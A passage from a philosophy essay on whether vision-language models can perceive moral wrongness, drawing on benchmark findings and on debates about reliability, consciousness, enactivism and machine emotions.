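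The models that changed their verdicts because of a tick failed a test of this kind. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a more disturbing failure, in which models that processed visual information reasoned worse about moral questions, showed more demographic bias, and became less sensitive to utilitarian considerations. Yan and colleagues, however, found that GPT-5 did slightly better overall with pictures than with written descriptions of the same scenes (77% against 73%), while several weaker models did much worse.

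Human observers can be biased and still perceive wrongs, so bias alone doesn't rule out moral perception in the models. But a person who could see the woman struggling would hardly approve of the man because of a tick drawn on the photograph. The tick's effect on the models suggests that their verdicts, even when correct, often depend on something other than what makes the act wrong.

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into noticing what matters, treating it as a reason, and changing one's decisions to fit. It is possible to do one of these without the others. Someone might know that pain counts against an act but be bad at reading faces, while a model might report that the woman is turning away but not treat this as counting against the man. Yan and colleagues tried to separate failures of noticing from failures of moral reasoning by replacing each picture with a description.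 If a model then gave the right answer, they attributed its original mistake to vision, and otherwise to moral reasoning. Larger models made fewer visual mistakes, but the moral ones largely remained. Better vision alone may therefore not be enough, although a description also leaves things out and could cause mistakes of its own.

Gudmunsen argues that an artificial system might respond to moral reasons and yet not be responsible for what it does, because it relies on deference to others' moral judgments. If the bus-stop model sent each picture to a panel of people and repeated their verdict, it would be passing on testimony, not perceiving anything. A trained model is different because it must apply what it learned from past verdicts to a scene nobody has judged.

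### Reliability in new cases

On a purely reliability-based account, the bus-stop model perceives the wrongness if its processing of the picture reliably produces correct verdicts without inference. It must also get new cases right, since otherwise it may only have memorized old ones. For instance, it should give the correct verdict on a picture of a care worker forcing food on an old man who has had enough, even if no picture in its training looked like that.

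Existing models aren't reliable enough by this standard. They also do worse after changes that shouldn't matter much, such as a change of language. When Yan and colleagues produced a Chinese version of their benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score for moral judgement fell from 73% to 63%. GPT-5's fell by only about one point, so this weakness may be shrinking in newer models.

Higher scores would not answer Crow's question of why a perceiver's mind follows true moral principles. A model trained on people's writings and ratings will tend to be right about an issue if those sources are mostly right, but it will learn their errors just as easily. A child who grows up in a cruel society also learns its errors, but she may later see something that overturns what she was taught. In *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law’s Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, van Grunsven (2026) writes that AI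 systems that learn from past court rulings may project those rulings into the future. Human judges, by contrast, mature and are eventually replaced.

The models in the experiments by Liu and colleagues changed their answers easily, but they were yielding to a user or an icon, whereas Tolstoy was responding to an execution. The equivalent for a model would be to reject something it had learned in training because of what a picture showed. None of these benchmarks tests for that. A good test would need a moral error that was common in the training material, and the researchers would have to be sure it was an error.

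### Conscious experience

Audi requires the moral character of the act to appear in consciousness in some way. A purely reliability-based account has no such requirement, and emotional intuitionism has one only if emotions must be felt. We have no agreed way to tell whether a model is conscious. If the model at the bus stop is not, then on Audi's theory it perceives no wrong, however well it meets the other conditions.

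Semler argues that consciousness isn't necessary for moral *agency*, which is roughly the capacity to act for moral reasons and be responsible for what one does. On Semler's account, a moral agent must act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand why things are wrong. None of these abilities seems to require conscious experience. A being that behaved and reasoned exactly like a person but had no experiences could know that it had harmed someone, explain why this was wrong and offer compensation. Semler thinks that anyone who denies that such a being is a moral agent must say what it lacks.

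Even if this is right, it doesn't follow that such a being could *perceive* wrongness. Semler points out that we can see or hear that people are in pain, but can also work it out from a description or from activity in their brains, and concludes that "what matters is whether this information is acquired—not how". That is plausible for moral agency, but whether someone perceives something depends on how they acquire the information. Someone who reads a police report about the bus stop may know as much as a bystander without having seen what happened.

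Semler's reply to Rodogno has the same limitation. Rodogno thinks we need moral emotions to use the concept of wrongness correctly, and compares someone without them to a blind woman whose device identifies the light frequencies of whatever she touches. Semler answers that the blind woman does have the concept of red, as Mary does before she leaves her black-and-white room. This is a good answer about concepts, but neither woman has seen anything red. If wrongness is like redness, the bus-stop model might have the concept of wrongness and apply it perfectly without perceiving that anything is wrong.

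Wrongness may not be like redness, however. Seeing red is hard to separate from experiencing how red looks, but Audi denies that we picture injustice. If injustice has no look, it is less clear what the unconscious model is missing. Audi would say that it lacks the felt sense that the man's act doesn't fit the situation. Yet the students in the masked-face experiments reacted to expressions they couldn't consciously identify. If they perceived those expressions, perception doesn't always require consciousness, and Audi would need a special reason to require it for perceiving wrongness.

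Those students were conscious of many other things, which may matter. Véliz, whom Semler quotes, thinks a moral agent needs at least some sense of what pleasure and pain are. Semler replies that we understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although we can't imagine what its suffering is like. But we do know what *some* suffering is like, so the example doesn't show that a being could understand suffering without having experienced any. Semler admits that nothing in existence has moral understanding without consciousness, which makes the claim partly speculative.

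Gudmunsen also denies that moral agents must be conscious, arguing that we can competently judge whether a non-human is a moral agent without knowing whether it is conscious. This argument is weak, because people can use a concept competently without checking everything it requires. Jewellers recognized gold for thousands of years before anyone knew about atomic numbers. Gudmunsen answers a similar objection by limiting the argument to non-humans, but a hidden requirement could apply to non-humans as well.

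### Being affected by another person

A more fundamental objection is that nothing matters to a machine. Janna van Grunsven uses "moral perception" for the way we perceive other people as beings with minds and lives who matter. For example, a parent who feels a child shivering and quickly wraps her up perceives the child's discomfort as calling for a response. Van Grunsven says that machines can't perceive people in this way, partly because it involves being affected by another person.

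Her reasons come from enactivism, a theory on which minds belong to living things that have to keep themselves alive in surroundings that matter to them. A living thing perceives its surroundings in terms of its own needs and abilities, so a hungry animal that eats apples sees an apple as something to grab and eat. Enactivists hold that without such needs, nothing would stand out as important. On this view, a bystander at the bus stop sees a person who needs help, while the model has only learned which words people use about such scenes.

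This is the strongest case against moral perception in machines because it casts doubt on whether the model has noticed anything that matters, not only on whether it also has a feeling. It might also explain some of the models' odd mistakes. If neither the woman nor the tick matters to a model, it has no reason of its own to ignore the tick.

But the objection depends on enactivism, which many philosophers reject. Van Grunsven contrasts enactivism with Jerry Fodor's view that perception is largely unaffected by background knowledge and produces neutral descriptions that we then evaluate in thought. Views between these two are also possible. For example, vision might learn to represent some acts as bad without depending on the perceiver's need to stay alive.

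Her sense of moral perception also differs from perceiving that an act has a moral property. A system that couldn't see the families in Audi's food line as people might still detect that one of them had received an unfair share. She could reply that the share is unfair only because the families matter, and that a system which misses this hasn't grasped the injustice. That reply would succeed if perceiving a property required grasping why it is important. But Mr Jaded's case suggested that someone can perceive rudeness or badness even when it no longer moves him.

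Being affected by others doesn't guarantee that we see them properly. Van Grunsven emphasizes that people often see the lives of autistic, disabled or Black people less fully than other lives. She reports that employers won 92% of the court cases under the Americans with Disabilities Act in the decade after it came into force. She thinks AI might help judges by pointing out where their perception tends to fail. A system could do this by detecting likely mistakes, without perceiving people as mattering.

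Something might matter to a different kind of machine. Ye argues that machine vision is already embodied, since it sees from a particular place with particular equipment, and that it both perceives and interprets what it sees. But a camera's position gives it a point of view only in the sense that a window has one. Gudmunsen's suggestion that moral agents might evolve from artificial organisms is more promising. If such an organism had to maintain itself in an environment that could destroy it, an enactivist who denied that anything mattered to it would have to explain why. Van Grunsven's objection therefore applies more clearly to today's models than to all possible machines.

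Van Grunsven's argument also doesn't rule out calm perception in human beings. Mr Jaded has needs and concerns, and other people have affected him all his life, even if he now feels nothing at Sam's rude remark. If van Grunsven is right, a moral perceiver must be capable of being affected by others, but it doesn't follow that the perceiver has to feel something on each occasion.

### Whether the models have emotions

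A model can be a counterexample to the exclusivity claim only if it has no emotions. We shouldn't rely on a model's own report to establish this, just as we wouldn't rely on Mr Jaded's. A model trained on human writing could output the claim that it was horrified, or that it felt nothing, whatever was going on inside it.

The bus-stop model has no heart, face or adrenaline, so it has no emotions on Prinz's bodily theory. Other theories put more weight on what an emotion does, which is to evaluate a particular object, hold attention and prompt action. A model could have an internal state that did these things even if it felt nothing.

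Researchers could look for such a state as they would look for a representation of wrongness, by finding a pattern of activity and then strengthening or suppressing it. But they could easily mistake other representations for anger at the man with the bottle. For example, the model has to represent the woman's fear to describe her as frightened, and continuing an angry letter requires it to represent how angry people write.

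A pattern would resemble anger at him more closely if it arose in response to what he was doing, kept the model's processing focused on the woman's face and hands, and made the model more likely to call for help. It should also fade if the next few frames showed that the two were actors rehearsing a scene. If the model still recognized the wrong after researchers suppressed this pattern, it would be doing so without even a functional counterpart of anger. If it didn't, a defender of the causal version could say that machines also need something like emotion. Whether the pattern was itself an emotion would depend on whether emotions have to be felt or embodied.

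If a model without emotions met the other conditions, the constitutive version would be false as a claim about every possible perceiver. Both the constitutive and causal versions could still be true of human beings.

The developmental version is harder to test with a model, because models learn from the writing of people who have felt anger, shame and sympathy. Emotion is therefore part of the history of a model's abilities, even if the model has never felt any. The same may be true of the playground supervisor. To remove emotion from a model's history, we would have to train it without any human moral judgements, and it is hard to see what would then correct it when it classified a cruel act as harmless.
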